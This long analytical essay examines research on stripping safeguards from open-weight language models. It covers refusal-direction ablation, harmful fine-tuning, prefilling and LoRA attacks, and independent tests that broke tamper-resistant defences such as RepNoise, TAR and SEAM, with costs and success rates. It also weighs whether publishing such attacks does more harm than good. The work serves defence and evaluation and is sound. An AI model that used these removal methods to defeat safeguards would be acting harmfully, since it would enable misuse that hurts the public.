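Arguments for publishing attacks often rely on experience from software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether that experience applies to AI. OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and critics had objected with arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe say those arguments work for software because patches are often easy to write, remove the flaw completely and spread quickly, and because attackers could often have found the flaw themselves.

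Locks are a counterexample. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it, it prompts people to look for a solution, and a good solution exists and can reach those who need it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

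Harmful fine-tuning would probably have spread without being published. Three groups published similar results in the same month, which suggests that capable attackers could have found it too. Publishing the refusal direction probably made more difference, because it came from more specialised research into models' internal activity.

Attackers also need very little skill to benefit, because someone else can apply the paper's method and upload the altered model. The Goldilocks zone then includes anyone who can download a file. The early papers gave defenders an important warning, but any solution can reach only future models. The conditions for publication are therefore clearly worse than for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected publication to increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the wider benefits of open science, so even a finding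 that publication increases misuse would not settle whether to publish.

### The first paper and the twentieth

The first papers on a type of attack probably do most of the harm and most of the good, because attackers and developers already know the main findings by the time later variants appear. In 2023, attackers could learn from the early papers that a few examples were enough to undo a model's refusals, and developers could learn that refusal training would not hold.

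Removing safeguards was also cheap long before the latest variants. Refusal-direction ablation cost less than $5 in 2024. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the head of an AI security company says that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now remove safeguards. A new variant that cut the cost from $5 to $3 would hardly change who can afford to do it.

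People who want to remove safeguards face obstacles besides price. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked altered models on Hugging Face before and after the release of a free tool that automates removal. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups who had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for a little over half of the models published after its release. The remaining 150 or so a month came from other methods or had no identifiable method, so output would probably have grown even without the tool.

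This supports the view that convenience matters, although the convenience came from packaged software. A paper that describes a variant without releasing usable code would presumably have a smaller effect. More altered models also do not necessarily lead to more use. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications using such models began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. At about that time, a popular service had made the models easier to install.

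Reliability is another obstacle for attackers. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, refusal-direction ablation is uncertain to work on the largest, most capable models and in many cases is likely to make them perform worse. A variant that reliably preserved such a model's abilities would give attackers something new.

Variants can also remove safeguards from models that resisted an earlier method, as the optimised variant did with Gemma 4 in Young's tests. A large model's size may protect it less than it once did. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, yet by early October 2026, less than two months after its launch, Hugging Face had taken down one altered copy marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another still available, whose creator claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

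The risk therefore comes mainly from variants that overcome some resistance, which also tend to teach researchers the most. A paper in the lowest grade, which only raises the success rate on a model whose safeguards anyone can already remove, offers little to either attackers or researchers. Danger is a weak objection to publishing most such papers, unless they come with a tool that makes removal much easier.

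Shevlane and Dafoe would object to judging each paper separately in this way. They argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the excuse that a paper adds little to existing literature. Twenty small improvements can together turn a specialist's job into a routine one, which is a good reason to have a common rule about releasing ready-to-run code. It is a weaker reason to treat the twentieth paper like the first, because no rule adopted now can withdraw what attackers already have.

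### Counting altered models

The best-known count comes from a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, in which Casper invited the audience to search Hugging Face for the words "uncensored" or "abliterated". The search returned about 7,000 results, which can include several copies of the same model.

Other researchers have searched more widely. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used a longer list of terms, including "roleplay" and "unlock", which don't necessarily indicate that anyone removed a safeguard. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from models and datasets they had labelled by hand, then used a machine learning system to find related ones.

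| Source | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Models without adequate safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, 2025 | Repositories matching a long list of terms | 8,608 |
| Casper, late 2025 | Search results for two words | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | Newly altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, same period | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
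| WYSU, May 2026 | Models with refusal-direction ablation | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 |

These figures do not form a trend. The July 2026 number is lower than Casper's, although 10a Labs found that output had risen sharply in between, so the difference probably comes from different search methods. 10a Labs' breakdown is the most useful. Of 17,727 search results, 10a Labs discarded 30% as false matches and classed only about a fifth as newly altered models. Most of the rest were copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, and three accounts had made 52% of those. A language model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

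None of these counts measures use. Hugging Face reports downloads but not how many people made them, and Sokhansanj points out that one person may download the same model repeatedly, for example when renting a new cloud machine. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' collection, with more than 19 million downloads, was an unmodified model that Mistral itself had released without safeguards. Labels can also exaggerate what a model will do. The 20 altered models Sokhansanj tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones.

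Separate evidence indicates that some people use these models for harm. 10a Labs identified 1,643 public applications built on them or recommending them, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The NPR report adds anecdotes, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement. None of these sources establishes how much more harm the models caused than unaltered models or web searches would have.

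It is even harder to establish whether papers caused the growth. The best evidence that they contributed is that Hugging Face listed about 600 models with refusal-direction ablation in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, and that these models now outnumber those altered in other ways. The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues made the technique widely known. But some of its users might otherwise have used fine-tuning, as one prolific producer had been doing since January 2024, before that paper appeared. There were also more capable models to alter. Chinese models such as Qwen went from 1% of new altered models in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The counts cannot separate these causes because none of them shows what would have happened without the papers.

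Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host models with their safeguards removed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for the same article, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from offering altered models to everyone. If he is right, controlling mass distribution may do more to limit misuse than withholding another variant.

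### What a stripped model can do

Removal research also lets developers and governments estimate what a model could do for an attacker without its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this purpose. The software removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning or refusal-direction ablation and compares the result with the original.

The comparison combines two tests. One uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that are harmless in themselves but indicate dangerous knowledge. The software reads off which of the four answers the model considers most likely, so a refusal can't hide what it knows. The other test measures how often the model complies with openly dangerous requests. Multiplying the results gives an estimate of what the toolkit's developers call effective dangerous capabilities:

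effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the increase in this number after safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it for five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

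Suppose removing safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest Llama models. The smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.50, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. The two look almost equally safe with safeguards in place, so a developer who tested only those versions would miss most of the difference between them. In the experiments, the gap between scores before and after removal widened with model size in both families.

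The absolute scores are less informative. A model that complied with every request but knew nothing would still score 0.25, because guessing gets 25% of the questions right. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. Fine-tuning typically lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although ablation had little effect. The models had only ordinary safeguards, and the team could not apply ablation to the largest Llama.

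Governments and competitors have begun to publish similar assessments of particular models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic, which sells competing models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities 12 days earlier. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic also found that the model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Such results can't undo a model's release, but they can show software makers and governments how urgently they need to fix the flaws it could exploit.

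The Safety Gap Toolkit revealed the gap using only methods from earlier papers. Gemma 4's resistance to one of those older methods suggests that they will not always be enough. Testers therefore need current variants, but the public may not need the code. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can publish their results and share some tools only with other scientists. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, since a rule that admitted only developers and government institutes would exclude many of the independent researchers who might find that a safeguard doesn't work.

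## Tamper-resistant safeguards and what independent tests found

A developer can usefully describe a safeguard on an open-weight model by stating what the attacker can do and how long the safeguard should hold. Qi and colleagues use safes as an example in their 2025 paper on durability. Some manufacturers sell safes with a rating such as TL-15, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, rather than claiming that the safe is impossible to open.

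A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that stays in force, or is costly to remove, when someone changes the model's weights. Its resistance under a given threat model can be defined as

resistance = cost of the cheapest permitted attack that removes the safeguard and leaves the model useful

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

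A safeguard's resistance is measured by the cheapest attack that succeeds, so testing can set only an upper limit on it. Suppose a designer tries ten attacks and the cheapest successful one costs $500. An eleventh that succeeds for $20 would lower the limit to $20, but one that fails would leave it at $500. A high figure may therefore mean only that few people have tried to break the safeguard.

### Three ways to build one

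In each step of fine-tuning, the software runs a batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts the weights. Most tamper-resistant designs try to keep these steps from helping an attacker.

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model until its internal activity on harmful questions and answers resembles random noise at every layer. This should leave little for fine-tuning to revive. According to Qi and colleagues, the designers reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The designers considered only fine-tuning attacks and acknowledged that sufficiently aggressive training could defeat the protection.

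TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack in advance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, build it as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, they used a scrambling method similar to RepNoise.
2. Simulate an attacker who briefly fine-tunes the model on harmful material.
3. Measure how much dangerous ability the attacked version has regained.
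4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that such an attack would regain less, while keeping the model's behaviour on ordinary text the same.
5. Repeat from the second step with another simulated attack.

In simplified form, the training minimises

a × (average dangerous ability after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary ability)

where the developer chooses a and b to balance safety against usefulness. The measure of dangerous ability also matters. When the designers trained the model simply to maximise the attacker's error, it disrupted the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker then recovered. Training it to be as uncertain as possible about the next word disrupted the whole simulated attack.

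Tamirisa and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while four other safeguards let scores recover to between 61% and 66%. TAR lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the versions for biology, chemistry and computer security. It did much less to protect refusals, with the TAR model complying with 63.9% of harmful test requests after attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

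The third design is the pretraining filter by O'Brien and colleagues. More than 90% of documents passed its keyword check, and the stricter version discarded the rest, including many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

Models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on the filtered data, resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity. But no defence in the study, alone or in combination, held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it a passage containing the answer.

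O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard biology test, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. But they were testing a method they had designed themselves, on fairly small models that they did not train to compete with the best of that size. Casper and colleagues mention that OpenAI researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. The method's success may depend on details that developers rarely publish.

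Defences applied during or after a customer's fine-tuning, such as protecting the opening words of an answer, work only if a company controls the training, so they cannot protect a downloaded copy.

### The same attacks, run again

A second-party test is run by researchers who did not design the safeguard. Qi and colleagues tested the models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released. They stayed mostly within each team's threat model and checked their setup with both teams.

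The RepNoise designers kept the training examples in a fixed order, so their attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues used the same code, data and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three training intensities, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model given the same attack.

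Independent testers also repeated three attacks from the TAR paper. That paper had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, not far below the original model's score.

The designers' figures all fell within the range of the new results, so they had reported them correctly. They had simply not seen how much the results could vary. An attacker with a private copy can check each attempt and keep the best one. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, then the average cost of one success is

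c / p

A defence that stops four runs out of five raises the attacker's average cost fivefold, perhaps from $10 to $50. This is some resistance, but far less than a single failed attack would suggest.

Other small changes also affected the results. Attacks became more reliable when the researchers replaced the designers' training software with a widely used alternative. The first released version of TAR appeared to be guessing on the biosecurity questions, but it scored above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its written answers. An updated version no longer had that weakness but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

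The test also cast doubt on the claim that these methods remove knowledge. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its biosecurity knowledge after training on text unrelated to biological weapons. The training data did not contain this knowledge, so it must have survived in the weights.

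Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making an attacker's first few steps so unstable that they damage the model. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected one training objective because it disrupted only the early steps, but the released model apparently still depended on much the same effect. When Qi and colleagues adapted an attack to account for this, it consistently recovered most of the knowledge.

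They also objected to reporting an average over attacks. In the version of the TAR paper they examined, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, which got past the safeguard in tests by both the designers and Qi and colleagues. An average can make a safeguard look successful even when some attacks defeat it, and an attacker would choose one of those. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be only 32.5%.

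That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, while the abstract that Tamirisa and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 claims "hundreds of steps". A later version of the paper cites Qi and colleagues and thanks several of them for discussions, so the outside test may well have contributed to the more modest claim.

### Attacks that need no training

The TAR paper states that its defense is against fine-tuning, not jailbreak prompts. Attackers need not limit themselves to fine-tuning, so Kuo and colleagues tried refusal-direction ablation and prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the answer. They tested TAR and a different type of safeguard called SEAM, which aims to train the model so that any change to the weights that improves its harmful answers also worsens its ordinary ones.

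The table shows attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests, before and after ablation, for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results by saying that attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16%, for a small TAR model, and 96%, for SEAM. The starting figure is wrong for TAR on HarmBench, where the success rate was already 29% before any attack.

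SEAM failed because it penalizes training the model on harmful answers, and ablation involves no such training. The percentages in the table count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, which favors the attacker and gives the judge model many chances to make a mistake. But the result is fairly robust. When the researchers limited the attack to ten versions, chosen in advance using separate requests, it still broke SEAM on 70% to 96% of requests.

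The evidence against TAR is weaker. With one version chosen in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 6%, hardly above the 5% without an attack. The results also vary within the paper, which gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same full search on HarmBench. In a separate experiment, ablation succeeded against a TAR model on 83% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 26% in the table. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM models, so some of the weaknesses might come from their versions rather than the designs.

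They also tried to fix the problem by simulating ablation during training, much as Yu and colleagues did in 2024. Combining this with TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 76.6% to 43.0% and of ablation attacks from 99.0% to 67.0%. The two protections seem to complement each other, though an attacker using ablation would still succeed on most requests.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, also tested safeguards without retraining the models. It covered three: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Malicious instructions combined with prefilling substantially increased harmful answers, and so did refusal-direction ablation. The paper recommends that developers test changes to prompts, internal activity and weights before releasing a model. (*Jailbreaking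 Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, also from ICML, describes the same attacks and almost the same results as Kuo and colleagues. It appears to be another version of their study, so it should not count as a further confirmation.)

The designers limited their claim to fine-tuning, and these results don't disprove it. But the results do show that the claim leaves out some of the attacks that take the least effort, which a real attacker would probably try first.

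### Nine attacks on 21 models

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is a much broader test. It applied nine attacks to each of 21 models, giving 189 combinations. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, using weights that the defences' designers had released. For each combination, software tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%.

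Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller preliminary experiments, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, a larger reduction than in the other defended models. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to that lower starting score, so someone who breaks the TAR model gets a much less capable model than someone who breaks the original. TAR's designers could count this as a form of protection,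 but legitimate users lose the same abilities.

In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, using the designers' recommended settings. None withstood the full set of attacks. Two cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks.

This method tends to favour the attacker. Picking the highest of 40 noisy scores selects lucky results as well as strong attacks. The general test also used only 560 questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points. The 10% loss limit is only 4.5 points at that level, so some attacks that did more damage than allowed could have passed. Errors of this size could change which defence ranks first, but they can hardly explain scores above 0.74 on every model.

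Even the ranking of defences has changed. An earlier abstract of TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, named a method called Triplet as a leading defence. The current abstract omits Triplet and reports that defences of this kind largely fail. TamperBench concentrates on safeguards that make a model refuse, so its results are little evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material.

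### An attacker who knows the defence

The tests by Kuo and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues used attacks that were already public. Zloczower and colleagues instead asked what would happen if the attacker had read the paper describing the defence. In older research on image classifiers, many defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning, ten of them published since 2025, and reduced them to two strategies. Twelve, including RepNoise and TAR, try to hold the model in place so that harmful training makes no progress. The other three, including SEAM, let the training succeed but make the model lose its ordinary abilities. Two new attacks defeated every defence the team tested, whichever strategy it used. The researchers argue that these defences obscure the route to harmful behaviour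 but leave the behaviour in the model.

This attack paper arguably adds new knowledge, because it breaks defences under the kind of attack they were meant to withstand and offers a common reason for their failure. The survey suggests that defence research also has a problem with variants, since ten recent papers mostly reworked a few existing ideas and shared the same gap in testing.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

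Casper and colleagues found that safeguards held up much less well in outside tests than their designers claimed. Designers often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues knew of no safeguard that had lasted more than several hundred fine-tuning steps in second-party tests.

Part of this gap arises because some claims count training examples while the tests count training steps. If each step uses 16 examples, training on 10,000 examples takes only 625 steps, so a claim of resistance to thousands of examples can be consistent with failure after several hundred steps. Units don't explain the gap for TAR, which was claimed to resist 5,000 steps but failed within 1,000 when Qi and colleagues tested it. TAR failed sooner in their tests because they repeated the attacks and varied them.

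The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attack's cost, because a step on a large model takes far more computing power than one on a small model, and a batch can contain eight examples or several hundred. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, that is about $100.

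Computing costs rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the same attack on a model 50 times larger would cost around $5,000. That might stop a hobbyist but not a criminal group, which could then share the result. Finding suitable training material may be a bigger obstacle when the model has never learned the subject, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how big.

The $100 figure is the most the designers spent on attacks that the filtered models survived, not the cost of breaking them. Casper and O'Brien worked on both the filtering study and the review that recommends filtering, so a thorough test by an unconnected team would be especially valuable.

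### What developers report before release

Casper and colleagues also examined what developers disclose. Among organisations that released a foundation model in 2025, they chose the ten whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documentation for each one's most popular release that year. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the model. The documentation for the other nine, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, did not mention such tests. Six of the ten described some filtering or selection of data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering.

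The reviewers stress that a developer may do more than it publishes. Their review also ends in October 2025, so it cannot show whether later releases came with removal tests. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 do not count as tests that came with a release, because Anthropic is a competitor and published them after Z.ai had released the weights.

OpenAI's test estimated how dangerous the model could become in an attacker's hands, whereas Qi and colleagues and TamperBench measured whether a particular safeguard would hold. If a model would not be dangerous without its safeguards, their failure matters much less.

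### What an honest test needs

The failures so far suggest that designers should at least name the attacks, budget and model that their claim covers. "Resists fine-tuning" is too broad for a safeguard that fails against LoRA, and "tamper-resistant" is too broad for one that fails against ablation.

The designer should then repeat each attack and publish the worst result along with the average. Even five failed attempts are weak evidence of safety. An attack that works 45% of the time will fail five times in a row in about 5% of cases, because

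0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

After five failures, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. Forty failures would lower that limit to about 7%. Repeating every attack 40 times on a large model would take a lot of compute, but a designer can first use many low-compute runs to find the most promising attacks and then repeat only those.

When testing a safeguard, the variety of attacks matters more than the number. Twenty versions of one method may reveal less than one attack of each major kind: prompting, changing internal activity, and fine-tuning with both harmful and harmless data. At least one attack should exploit what the attacker knows about the defence, because standard attacks weren't written for that defence and may miss its weaknesses.

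A designer also has to report how much ordinary ability the safeguard removes compared with the original model. Measuring only the further loss during an attack would make a badly damaged model look strong. The tests should include harmless questions close to the restricted subject, because TAR's updated version had problems with ordinary biology that a general score could easily hide.

Finally, outside testers should evaluate the safeguards, because they can bring attacks that did not shape the design. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that they chose many of their 26 attacks during early experiments and added others that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means that they had already used many of the attacks in the final evaluation to develop the safeguard.

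Outsiders can make mistakes too, and a paper may attract more attention for reporting a broken defence than a sound one. The fairest arrangement is for designers to release the protected model and code, and for testers to show the designers their setup before publishing. The tests by Qi and colleagues are more convincing than those by Kuo and colleagues partly for this reason.

An accurate summary of TAR might be that an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model scores close to chance on biosecurity questions after most fine-tuning attacks of up to 500 steps, but that LoRA fine-tuning defeats the safeguard. Outside testers also recovered more than 60% accuracy by repeating attacks from the original paper, and the model loses 12.6 points on unrelated subjects. This summary is less impressive than the original claim, but a developer could use it to make a decision.

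### Whether a higher cost is enough

Designers can reply that it is unreasonable to dismiss a safeguard because someone eventually broke it. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks a method can withstand. Qi and colleagues accept that existing methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection under a weaker threat model can still be useful.

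Some evidence supports this view. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack that used little training and a small share of harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. None of the defences they tuned withstood the full-strength attack. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, all five safeguards made fine-tuning less successful, TAR by 26 points.

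Modest resistance is useful against the weak attack, which resembles an accident, such as a hospital fine-tuning a model without noticing a few harmful examples in its data.

Deliberate attackers are much harder to deter this way, because many people can use one stripped copy of a model. If removing a safeguard costs $100 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is one cent per download. At $1,000, it would still be only ten cents. The cost has to be high enough to stop everyone able and willing to publish a stripped copy, or at least to delay them until the model is no longer attractive. Resistance could matter more for a very large model, which few people can afford to retrain, or for an attacker who needs secrecy and does not want to rely on a stranger's upload.

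Tamper-resistant training also makes the model less capable for legitimate users, whether or not anyone attacks it, which may be one reason why none of the ten popular developers reported using it. For harms that depend on specialist knowledge, the case for data filtering is stronger. It barely reduced general ability in its designers' tests, and an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of merely uncovering it.

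## Whether publication incentives favour attack papers

Few safeguards for open-weight models have held up under independent testing. One proposed reason is that researchers earn more credit for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. Zhang makes this argument about AI security in general, citing a count in which attack papers outnumber defence papers. In research on harmful fine-tuning, however, there are about three defence papers for every attack paper.

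### A count of 1,162 papers

Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews from leading security and privacy conferences into attacks and defences. Zhang classified papers with elements of both by their main contribution, and excluded surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no clear main contribution. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

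Security venues had published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues had published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12 to 1. Individual conferences differed more widely:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
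| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | General AI | 0.95 |
| ICML | General AI | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | General AI | 0.82 |

All four security conferences lean towards attack papers, so Zhang suspects a field-wide norm. But much of the research on safeguards in language models goes to general AI conferences. ICLR, for example, published both the TAR paper and Qi and colleagues' tests of TAR. Even if security reviewers prefer attacks, that may explain little about papers on open-weight models.

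Attack papers pulled ahead in about 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, which Zhang attributes mainly to the time reviews take to cover recent work.

Zhang also calculated ratios for 15 other surveys and found an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. Averaging ratios exaggerates how far attack papers outnumber defence papers, because a survey with twice as many attacks counts as 2, while one with twice as many defences counts as 0.5. Those 15 surveys together cite 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, or 1.68 to 1. Zhang's appendix lists another survey, on making models forget training data, with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers but no ratio. Including it lowers the combined ratio to 1.45.

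### How much a citation count can show

The totals depend heavily on which topics the reviews cover. One review in Zhang's sample covers attacks by someone who can't see inside the model, and it cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another covers mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter a model's output, and it cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the first review lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the second instead raises it to 1.92.

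Reviews of the same topic can cite very different mixes of attack and defence papers. Zhang includes two 2026 surveys of jailbreaking. One cites 41 attack papers and 8 defence papers, and the other cites 25 and 31.

Labelling a paper as attack or defence also requires judgement. Kuo and colleagues' paper would probably count as an attack paper, since its title describes defences as "susceptible to simple attacks", but it also proposes a defence.

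A count of published papers also can't show what reviewers prefer, because it leaves out the papers they rejected. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 attack papers and 400 defence papers, and accepts 20% of the attacks and 30% of the defences. It will publish 200 attacks and 120 defences, although its reviewers favour defences. ICLR makes its reviews public, including those of many rejected papers, so somebody could calculate its acceptance rate for each kind of paper. Even equal rates wouldn't fully settle whether incentives favour attack papers, since researchers who expect harsh reviews may never write the paper.

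Zhang points out that companies have reasons to keep their defences private, while an academic who finds a weakness has every reason to publish it. Some of the lead that attacks have over defences in published work may therefore be due to companies not disclosing their defences.

### The tally for harmful fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues, who wrote the main survey of harmful fine-tuning, also maintain a public reading list on it. Ecosyste.ms' June 2025 copy, *awesome_LLM-harmful-fine-tuning-papers*, has 21 entries under attacks and 63 under defences. Its November 2025 copy has 35 under attacks and 107 under defences. By June 2026 the list had 179 entries of all kinds, according to Context Awesome's *awesome_llm-harmful-fine-tuning-papers*, which doesn't count attacks and defences separately.

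A few papers appear twice in the list, including the one on TAR. But even if a quarter of the defence entries in the November copy were duplicates, defences would still outnumber attacks by more than two to one. The people who keep the list design defences, so they may notice new defences more readily than new attacks. The list also covers only fine-tuning, so it can't show the balance of attack and defence papers on refusal-direction ablation.

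The latest version of the survey by Huang and colleagues, which covers work up to February 2026, lists 23 attacks and 38 selected defences. Only 12 of those defences act before a developer releases the model. The other 26 act during or after fine-tuning, so they work only for hosted services, not for downloaded models.

| What is counted | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
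| Zhang's 16 reviews | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Reading list, June 2025 | 21 | 63 | 0.33 |
| Reading list, November 2025 | 35 | 107 | 0.33 |
| Survey tables, 2026 | 23 | 38 | 0.61 |
| Survey tables, only defences that act before release | 23 | 12 | 1.92 |

For open-weight models, the survey's tables have nearly two attacks for each defence. If the same share of defences in the longer November list acted before release, there would be about 34 of them, almost equal to the 35 attacks. Both figures are imprecise because some of the attacks exist only to get past a company's data checks, and some of the defences that act before release also assume a hosted service. *Booster* (Huang, 2025), a talk about one such defence, assumes that a provider like OpenAI controls the fine-tuning.

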